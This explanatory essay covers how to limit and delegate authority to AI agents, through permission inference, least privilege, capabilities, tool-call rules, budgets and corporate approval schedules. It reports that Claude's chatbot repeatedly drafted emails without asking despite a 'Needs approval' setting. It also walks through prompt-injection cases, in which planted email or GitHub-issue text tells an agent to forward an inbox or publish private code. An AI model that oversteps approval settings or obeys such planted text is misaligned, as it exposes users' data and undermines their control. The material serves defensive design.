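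When an owner's decision in a particular case conflicts with the owner's own rule, which judgment is better depends on why the owner departed from the rule. A practical test is whether the owner would be willing to write the exception into the rule. Suppose the owner has banned new suppliers to prevent scams but approves an order from one at six in the evening. If the owner approved it because the supplier is a well-known chain, the owner can add an exception for established chains the next morning. If the owner approved it only to get home sooner, the owner wouldn't want to add that exception and should have followed the rule.

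### Adjusting each to the other

John Rawls described a general version of this procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. People start with principles that seem right and with judgments about particular cases that they feel confident about. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing on reflection, and they continue until the principles and judgments fit together. They may reject a principle because it leads to a horrible result, or recognize a judgment as prejudice because it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

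Common-law courts do something similar over decades. Caputo describes how a judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions, extends it to the new case and gives reasons that later judges can use, so the meaning of a rule becomes clearer as courts apply it to varied facts. Precedent also partly commits judges in advance, because it binds them even to decisions they disagree with. But the earlier cases often support several rules equally well, and the judge must then choose among them based on values such as justice or good policy.

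Software that builds policies from a user's approvals faces the same choice. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that storing each approval as its own rule hardly reduces the number of prompts, since the next request will concern a slightly different file. Its system therefore looks for a more general rule that fits the user's decisions. If the user has let the agent read two files in a project folder, the system can merge those approvals into one rule that lets the agent read files throughout the folder. An ideal version would look for the smallest set of rules that fits all the user's decisions.

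Looking for the smallest policy that explains a user's past decisions is risky if the user almost never refuses. When every past decision was an approval, that policy is a single rule that allows everything, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. The system can limit the damage by widening a rule only one step at a time, such as from a file to its folder, but somebody still has to decide whether each step is justified. Yan cites tests of another system, Janus, in which a rule that suited one decision did not always suit a later one.

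More approvals won't necessarily show what the user had in mind. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which people compare pairs of AI answers. A user wrote the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely asked for clarification. The person comparing them preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that one-sentence explanation, the choice could easily have been read as a liking for detail.

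Past choices also reveal little about rare disasters. An owner who has never seen the agent try to sign a five-year lease has never refused one, so no rule drawn from past decisions will forbid it. Bell and colleagues compared people's reasons for preferring particular answers with the principles other people said AI should follow when asked before using a model. The reasons were mostly about direct and helpful answers, while safety and fairness came up much more often in the principles. When Bell and colleagues combined principles from both sources, survey participants strongly preferred the result to a list inferred from choices alone, although models trained on the two lists scored about the same on standard tests.

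This suggests that the owner of a standing policy should write the prohibitions on rare and serious actions in advance and base the rules for routine orders on cases already decided. Yan proposes two tools that would help. Before a user picks a rule, the software could show typical actions it would cover, so that the user sees the hard cases while still drafting. Later, if the user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. A short explanation of each refusal would also help by showing how broadly the refusal is meant to apply.

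To adjust their rules and their case-by-case decisions to each other, people must be able to change the rules after they see how they work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did allow this.

Even with good tools, the process may not produce an answer. When the researchers in Brazil had people consider the abstract question and the concrete case together or one after the other, people showed no single pattern in how they resolved the conflict. Hart's second handicap, "our relative indeterminacy of aim", may partly explain this. Someone who writes a rule often hasn't decided what they would want in cases they haven't imagined. The owner who banned new suppliers may never have weighed the risk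 of a scam against a week without toner. Until the owner does, even a perceptive agent has no settled preference to infer.

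## Limiting what the agent can reach

The owner of the small firm can tell the purchasing agent never to spend more than $500 on an order, or can give it a payment card that declines anything larger. The instruction works only if the agent reads it correctly and follows it, whereas the card works even if a seller's web page misleads the agent into thinking the limit no longer applies. But the card also declines the $620 printer, even if the agent has good reasons to buy it.

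Computer scientists worked out the principles behind such limits in the 1970s, when many people shared one machine. The best known is least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles, along with denying access by default and checking every attempt at access (complete mediation).

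Default denial means that the system refuses everything that no rule permits. The argument for it is that people notice omissions sooner. If the owner leaves a supplier off a list of approved suppliers, an order fails and somebody complains that day, whereas orders to a supplier left off a list of banned ones go through, and nobody may notice for months.

Complete mediation means that the system checks permission for every access. A system that checks the agent's access to a folder in the morning and relies on that result all day will keep giving the agent files after the owner withdraws permission at noon.

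### The confused deputy

A system can record permissions with the resource or with the user or program that needs it. An access control list is attached to a resource, such as a file, and names everyone who may use it. A user or program can instead hold a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names.

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that access control lists and capabilities differ in how programs request access, though many people regard them as equivalent because both can record the same facts about who may use what. With an access control list, a program names a file and the system then looks up whether the program may use it, whereas a capability both names the file and permits its use. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani,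 Garg and Rezk, proves formally that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when naming and permission are separate. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The staff wanted statistics on how customers used it, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records.

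Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. A compiler that refused every file name in its own directory would block some legitimate requests. If it refused only the name of the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed. Tymshare changed the system so that the compiler could specify, for each request, whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

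With capabilities, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer gives it a ticket for the file that should receive the debugging notes. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, so nobody needs to write a special check.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. An AI agent has a harder version of this problem because it carries its user's credentials while reading emails and web pages written by strangers. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the agent may obey it, and the mail server would accept the request because it comes from an authorized user's account. This attack is known as prompt injection.

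Hardy's programmers knew which authority the compiler should use for each file, but a language model receives its user's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Capabilities don't help if the agent holds a ticket to send anything to anyone, so the owner has to limit how many tickets it holds.

### Passing authority on

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents, which then need some access of their own. Attenuation is the rule that authority can shrink as one agent passes it to another but can never grow. *Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes this rule by defining a scope as permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted kinds of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When delegation combines two scopes, the result is (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂). The new agent gets only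 the permissions that appear in both scopes and every prohibition that appears in either.

Suppose the firm's agent may deal with suppliers A, B and C. It may read catalogs, place orders and change the delivery address, but it may not change the address and place an order in the same task. The agent asks a sub-agent to compare prices and requests access for it to suppliers B, C and D, with permission to read catalogs and send email. The sub-agent can only read the catalogs of B and C. It can't deal with supplier D or send email because the first agent never had permission to do either.

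If the sub-agent runs on another company's computers, the firm also needs a way to prove what access it granted. One method is a signed credential that states the limits and that any service can verify. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that tie such a credential to a particular request, or let its holder narrow the access it grants but not widen it.

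Most online services still use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app see your calendar. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that the contents of an OAuth token are fixed once a service issues it, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. They propose grants with conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds, that the system checks when the grant is used.

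Attenuation does not correct misunderstandings, so a sub-agent with only the permissions it needs may still compare prices for the wrong paper. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches in intent can spread quickly down a long chain if each agent simply passes on what it received.

### Rules on tool calls

An AI agent affects the outside world through tool calls. Each call contains a tool's name and the details of the request, called arguments, such as the recipient of an email. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks every call against a list of rules. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

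Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so an AI model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

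In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a colleague's email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes to let the agent read email and post to Slack. This widens the rules, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient, and this change takes effect automatically.

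One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the system blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary. If the message had led the model to propose a new rule, the solver would have flagged the change for approval. The approver would then have to distinguish this request from the earlier one, which also came from an email.

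Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. On a second test, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

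These results came from a setup that automatically approved every widening of the rules, to represent a careless user. So the solver's check couldn't stop anything, and the protection came from the rules the model wrote. Fewer attacks succeeded when the system refused every widening, and none did when a person reviewed the first set of rules and each later widening. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, which makes careful review more realistic than it is for someone facing hundreds of prompts a day.

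### One repository's issues

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent connects through GitHub's official tool server, using a token that gives it access to every repository the developer can open. The task needs about two tools, but *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) found that this server exposed more than 90, including one that deletes files.

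Outsiders can post issues on a public repository, and an issue could contain a hidden instruction to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. If the agent followed it using the broad token, GitHub would treat the request as authorized, just as Tymshare's operating system did.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's access. For this task, they might look like this:

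| Level | With the broad token | With a grant for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | More than 90 | List issues and read an issue |
| Calls | Any tool at any step | Either tool, until the summary is finished |
| Arguments | Any repository | The named repository |
| Data returned | Everything the tool finds | Issue text, with any passwords removed |
| Delegation | A sub-agent can get the whole token | A sub-agent gets this grant or less |

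With the narrow grant, the agent has no tool that could carry out the hidden instruction. The text of an issue could still distort the summary, for example by leading the agent to describe a serious bug as fixed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends giving an agent that sorts issues permission to read them and add labels, but no token that can change code.

Existing software often makes such narrow grants difficult. GitHub sets permissions for a whole job in an automated workflow, so each step also holds permissions that only other steps need, according to *Granite* (2025). *Options, Not Clicks* describes a user who gives a search tool standing permission to run in one project folder. The tool can still search the user's home folder, because the permission covers the tool and not its arguments.

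The tools a server offers can also change. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* notes that nearly all programs that connect agents to tools switch on new tools automatically. If an update added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent would have it without anyone's approval. A list of two permitted tools would block the new one.

Excess access is also common outside GitHub. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed that 6,590 could do more than their tasks required. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research that found unnecessary requests for access in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web.

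### Finding the smallest grant

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, tries to compute the least access that a task needs. It starts from the agent's plan and from which of a service's permissions include others. For example, permission to edit a calendar usually includes permission to read it. MiniScope assigns each permission a weight and uses an optimization program to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan.

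There may be no single smallest grant that suffices, a possibility that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) investigates. Suppose the only GitHub grants that would cover the summary were either to read everything in this repository or to read the issues in all repositories. Neither contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about exposing this project's code or other projects' bug reports. MiniScope uses its costs to choose between them, so whoever sets those costs has to know what the developer cares about.

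The smallest grant also depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from company records, which it can either process on the company's own computers or send to an outside service. Even a grant that exactly fits the second plan lets the assistant disclose records that the first plan would have kept inside the company.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading AI models, when predicting which permissions a task needs, left out necessary ones and granted unused or sensitive ones. A model told to be stricter would grant fewer unused permissions but would probably leave out more necessary ones.

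### What users can set and change

Ordinary users rarely get this much control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner sorted 21 research papers and open-source systems by what users can specify, who translates it into rules and what enforces the rules. Six systems accept instructions in plain language and five offer a fixed menu, such as always, once or never; one of these systems does both. Three use security labels, two accept structured rules and one lets users write program code. The other five ask users for no settings and predict a policy from the request or its context.

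Nine of the 21 systems can apply the user's settings exactly as entered, seven use AI to predict a policy, and four use AI to translate what the user wrote. Twelve enforce the policy automatically without relying on AI. No system combines little work for the user, a formally precise policy, and enforcement without AI judgment.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of these, including MiniScope, allow this only between sessions. In those two, a user who notices a mistake during a long session has to end the session to correct it.

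Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action under a permission policy, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, lets users turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once. Claude's chatbot has a "Needs approval" setting, but it created an email draft under that setting without asking. This happened again at least three times in June and July, and Michael and Roesner reported it to Anthropic.

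They also found no way to withdraw folder access from a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions start without the permission, but old sessions still have it when reopened. To end that access permanently, a user has to change operating system settings or uninstall the program.

### When work outlasts the permission

Where a system does allow revocation, the simplest method is a relay. Miller and colleagues describe a person who gives a program access to the relay instead of to the resource itself. The firm's owner could give the purchasing agent a relay that forwards its orders to a supplier. If the owner shuts off the relay, neither the agent nor any sub-agent it shared the access with can place more orders, because none of them had direct access to the supplier.

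Shutting the relay doesn't stop orders that have already passed through it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the system lowers the agent's trading limit. If the worker program that submits orders treats this one as already approved, it will submit it anyway.

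Shajari's remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority. This requires a check at the place where the order takes effect, which rejects the order if, for example, it was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

An agent is harder to cut off correctly when more than one person has authorized it. Suppose the owner and the bookkeeper have each authorized the same invoicing agent, and the owner withdraws permission. *VERA* (2026) holds that the agent should lose only the access that no other valid chain of permission supports, so it keeps whatever the bookkeeper granted. A system that cuts off everything below the owner removes too much. If it covers only one company's computers, it can also miss sub-agents that run elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that even cutting off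 every sub-agent may leave in place a message or reservation that another system has already accepted.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore treats revocation as a series of steps. The system marks all dependent grants as invalid, stops new work, and cancels or contains running actions depending on their side effects. It reports any agent it can't reach, records what has already happened, and calls a person if the process takes longer than promised. Stopping everything at once can also do harm. If the purchasing agent is stopped after canceling the old supplier's standing order but before placing one with the new supplier, the firm may run out of paper.

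### Permitted actions can still be mistakes

The overpriced $480 toner order passes every check described here. Rules on tool calls limit which orders the agent can place, but the agent still has to choose among them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product when several products are allowed. *Trust Is Not a Score* makes a related point about permitted actions based on outdated information, such as an order that relies on last month's stock count.

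Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If one agent is allowed to read staff files, another is allowed to email outsiders, and the two can exchange messages, the files can leave the firm. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that companies check for such combinations across all their agents before deploying them.

Human employees often hold back from actions their access allows. As Shajari notes, they worry about their jobs and reputations, and they know from professional norms when to ask first. A firm can't assume that an AI agent with the same broad access will show the same restraint, so it has more reason to limit the agent's access.

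Limiting an agent's access requires someone to predict what the task will need. If the limits are too tight, the agent can't replace a broken printer while the owner is on a flight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure these wrong refusals and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a system prevents.

The prediction also involves value inference, because whoever writes the grant has to judge which costs and disclosures the principal would accept. In Progent, an AI model makes much of that judgment when it writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Without any later changes, those rules cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

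## Budgets and other limits on the running total

With only the $500 limit on each order, a purchasing agent that placed fifty orders a day could spend $25,000 daily without breaking a rule, so the firm also has its monthly cap. An agent can get around a per-order limit by accident, as employees sometimes do on purpose by splitting a purchase.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes its own check, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because no single purchase shows what the agent has already spent.

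To catch late changes to the total, a system also has to check it just before the action takes effect. In another of their examples, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks an account at $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but nothing checks the account again.

Tracking spending is harder when several agents share a budget. Suppose the firm has $600 left this month, and two sub-agents both see that balance and each order $400 of goods. Each order is within the balance, but together they come to $800. The usual remedy is to reserve the money before ordering and release it if the order falls through. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, counts outstanding reservations toward its daily, weekly and monthly totals. These totals cover rolling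 periods, so an agent can't spend a full month's money on January 31 and another on February 1.

A limit written into an agent's credentials doesn't track the running total. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, the budget in a signed token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. Separate software has to add up spending across all the tokens.

### A limit on the average

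Researchers who train software to make sequences of decisions have a standard way to write down a budget, the constrained Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the agent's action brings a reward *r*ₜ and a cost *c*ₜ, and both can depend on chance. The problem is to find the way of acting that

maximizes E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Σ sums over the steps in one run, E averages over all the ways a run could go, and *d* is the budget. For the firm, the reward might be a well-stocked office, the cost might be dollars spent, and *d* might be $5,000 for a one-month run.

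This limit is weaker than the owner's cap because it applies only to the average. An agent that spends nothing in nine months out of ten and $50,000 in the tenth spends $5,000 a month on average, so it meets the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) looked for this pattern in simulated robots that lose points for entering hazardous areas. The budget was an average loss of 25 points a run. Most of the training methods they tested on navigation tasks exceeded it. The one that met it lost an average of 19 points a run, but 139 in its worst tenth of runs, and it made little progress on the task.

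Tighter constraints didn't help in the navigation task Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, because the robots stopped doing useful work before their worst runs came within budget. But in some simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst runs within budget without losing much performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when runs that are both safe and productive are common.

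An average can also conceal high costs within a single run. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that low early costs can offset high later ones, and proposes requiring the constraint to hold anew from every point the process can reach.

For a spending limit, the owner can avoid these problems by having a counter outside the agent refuse any order that would take the total over $5,000. But the agent may then spend the whole amount by the 12th and leave the office without toner until the end of the month. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests limiting each action according to how much budget and time remain. If the firm had $300 left and two weeks to go, its limit per order might fall from $500 to $100.

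### A budget for access

Access to files and systems adds up as well. An attacker who misleads an agent can do more the longer the agent can change a company's code and the more projects it can change. When an agent's tasks keep changing, a fixed grant can rarely limit it to the access it needs, a principle known as least privilege. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose that an agent start with little access and borrow more when it needs it. Their example is a programming assistant whose user works on 50 code repositories, 48 of them private.

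| Part | What it does | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, free of charge | Read issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can borrow | Read and change code in all 50, and propose changes |
| Ceiling | What it can never have, at any price | Deletion, administrative changes and one forbidden combination |
| Lease | How long a loan lasts | Up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
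| Budget | What the agent pays with | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The agent uses up its budget for every minute it holds borrowed access. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The amount used per minute is the total weight of what the agent has borrowed, times a multiplier that rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of three parts: text written by strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. If the share of these parts already present is φ, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ). One part makes it 1.5 and two make it 3, and the system refuses the third.

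Access still counts toward the running total after the agent returns it, because the agent may remember what it read. Repeated requests temporarily use more of the budget. The agent loses leased access when the lease ends, and it loses all access above the baseline when the budget reaches zero.

These rules limit how much access an agent can hold over time. Let *e*(*t*) be the total weight of borrowed access at time *t*. Over a period of length *T*,

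∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b*₀ + *rT* + Δ,

where *b*₀ is the budget at the start, *r* is the refill rate and Δ is any extra the owner approves. The agent pays at least one unit a minute for each unit of weight, and it can't spend units it doesn't have. Starting from a full budget in the example, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, the equivalent of write access to five repositories for the whole hour. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent, apart from a small allowance for delays in withdrawing access. It does require every route to the repositories to pass through the system that issues the leases, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption.

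In one task, the user asks the agent to repair a public project whose latest version no longer builds. The agent first borrows read access to find the fault. Strangers can post on the project, so the multiplier is 1.5, and six minutes of access use 9 units. The agent then borrows write access. With it, the agent could change something outside, so the multiplier rises to 3 and the rate to about 14 units a minute, including a small addition for the second request. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both permissions, having used another 84 units. In total, it has used 93 units and held write access for six minutes. An agent that borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in all.

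The simulation uses settings chosen to show how the model behaves, and it assumes that the agent tries to save units. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether real AI agents would respond to such prices. An agent has no reason of its own to save, so its developers would have to give it one.

In a second task, a stranger posts instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute until the remaining budget can't cover a ninth. The budget still lets the agent read eight repositories, but the ceiling stops it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore stress that their budget limits exposure, not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that owners prohibit actions whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each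 one.

### Budgets for what can't be undone

Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can make up for at a cost, and those it can't make up for. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy before the agent deletes or overwrites anything. The system can't take back a sent email, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

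The third class is awkward for a firm with many agents, because most purchases are partly refundable and asking about each one would bring back the flood of approval prompts. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared account that charges each action for the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other repairs. If the small firm's supplier takes back toner for a 10% fee, a $480 toner order would use up $48 of this budget. A $480 order of letterhead printed with the firm's name, which can't be returned, would use up the full $480.

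They tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000 at a time, at a company that tolerated $250,000 of such losses a day. A warning of rising prices gave every agent a reason to buy at once. With limits on single orders and on how often each agent could buy, every order passed, and the losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. The shared budget kept losses within the company's tolerance in every run. It let through all the routine orders placed before the rush but only 14% of the rush, and once the budget was used up, later orders had to wait.

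The result depends on correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charges at half the right amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without any warning. When the charges were four times too high, the agents could buy only 5% of the value they wanted, but a manager would notice that quickly, so it makes sense to charge too much when in doubt. A harder problem arose when the event behind the rush also cut the typical refund from 75% to 25% of the price. In that case, 59% of runs exceeded the limit while the account still showed money left.

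The term "irreversibility budget" comes from Subramanyam Sahoo's earlier proposal for military AI agents. That proposal adds up the charges and requires a person to authorize more. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group that reacts to the same events.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On August 1, 2012, an automated system at the American broker Knight Capital traded stocks too fast for case-by-case consultation. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

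The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a missing count. Knight's software filled a large order by sending many small ones to the market. An old part of the program had counted the shares bought and stopped when the large order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in the program in 2005 and never retested the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers but not the eighth. When trading opened, a signal meant for the new software started the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

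Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. If the $6.65 billion built up evenly, it passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits and sent no alerts. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

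SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, already required better controls. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it applied in full by the end of November 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to limit the total for each customer and for the firm, and to reject orders that would exceed these limits. Brokers must also reject apparent duplicates and single orders with an unreasonable price or size. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (*Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013).

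In *Market Access Rule*, the industry regulator FINRA lists ways brokers still mismanage their limits. Some set limits unsuited to their business, or raised a limit during the day and failed to make sure it went back down. Others relied on several separate controls and never looked at the combined total. FINRA also distinguishes a hard block, which rejects an order, from a soft block, which holds it until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. For the small firm's agent, a soft block at $4,000 and a hard one at $5,000 would give the owner a chance to review its spending before the money ran out.

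### Spending mandates for shopping agents

Payment companies are building similar limits for consumers. In September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an AI agent can use without asking before each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval. Visa was still rolling out its own product.

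Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for recording what a shopper has authorized, and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. The FIDO Alliance reports that the updated version lets an agent buy while the user is away, on instructions given beforehand. Nishant Kaushik, the association's chief technology officer, explains that the record, called a mandate, has two stages. An open mandate sets out the user's goals, budget and allowed means of payment. Once the agent has a final basket, the mandate closes and authorizes a specific amount for that checkout. For example, a user might authorize up to $150 for toner on a particular card, and the closed mandate would then cover one basket for $138.

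These systems are at an early stage. In July 2026, the software company Lumar (2026) found early pilots of Google's protocol but no verified use by outside companies in normal business. Shoppers are also hesitant. Sataua cites a survey of American and British fashion shoppers, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance.

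A spending cap also leaves out much of what a principal has in mind. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that finds a cheaper offer from another seller can accept it and stay well under the card's limit, but the purchase goes beyond what the company approved. Mastercard keeps a record of the cardholder's instructions, which could help settle disputes over such purchases. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside those instructions, Mastercard pointed to that record and didn't name anyone.

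### Choosing what to count

Dollars are an easy unit for a purchasing agent's budget, but they can measure either price or likely loss. The returnable toner and the printed letterhead use the same share of the budget if it counts price, but the letterhead uses ten times as much if it counts likely loss. Somebody also has to choose the limit. The SEC's staff told brokers in 2014 that setting one takes "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary published by Mondaq, and offered no formula.

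Access to information has no natural unit. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed counting access to secrets in tokens. Parkinson and colleagues quote its definition of one token as the risk of letting an average employee with a Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. The risk of any other access, such as giving someone a printed copy or showing a document to a less reliable employee, would then have to be measured in tokens.

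Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute values of their weights are arbitrary, though the order need not be. Their limit on access holds for any positive weights, so it can't show whether the weights are sensible. If writing had a weight of 9 instead of 3, the limit for an hour would still be 900 units, but it would allow write access to fewer than two repositories instead of five. A software company might think 3 is about right, but a hospital might care much more about who reads its records than about who edits its website, and so want a different order.

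An owner can avoid a common unit by keeping several budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a constrained decision process that allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler expect that data leaks, outages and reputational damage may need separate accounts. But separate limits still imply a trade-off. If sharing one more customer record with a supplier would save the firm $200 and the owner keeps a limit that forbids it, the owner is treating that record as worth at least $200.

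An action that nobody thought of when setting the charges won't have one. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would charge it at the highest rate among the kinds of action it might belong to. That works if the system can tell that the action is unfamiliar. But if a supplier offers the purchasing agent a free trial that turns into a $90-a-month subscription, the trial costs nothing on the day the agent accepts it, so the firm's monthly budget would record a $0 purchase.

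## Approval limits and reserved matters in companies

The monthly budget doesn't prevent the free trial because the budget limits only spending. Companies faced this problem with human employees long ago, so their approval rules also depend on the kind of decision. At the Australian mining company AVZ Minerals, for example, a manager who can spend almost $50,000 on budgeted supplies can't sign even a small lease.

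A company's board of directors keeps some decisions, called reserved matters, for itself and delegates the rest. Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026) is a typical list from a large British company. Mitie's board must approve the annual budget, the dividend policy and any major move into a new line of business. It must also approve the register of everyone else's approval limits, including the chief executive's, and any change to the list of reserved matters, so executives can't widen their own authority by rewriting the documents that define it. The owner of a small firm loses this protection if the purchasing agent can edit its own settings.

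### Three decisions at a mining company

A delegation-of-authority schedule gives each rank below the board a limit for each type of decision. This example omits several ranks and most types of decision from the schedule in AVZ Minerals' *Levels of Authority Policy* (2020). Amounts are in US dollars.

| Decision | Supervisor | Discipline manager | Finance chief | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
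| Purchase within budget | Under $100 | Under $50,000 | Under $2.5 million | Under $5 million | Above $5 million |
| Purchase outside budget | No | No | Under $500,000 | Under $1 million | Above $1 million |
| Operating lease | No | No | No | Under $1 million | Above $1 million |
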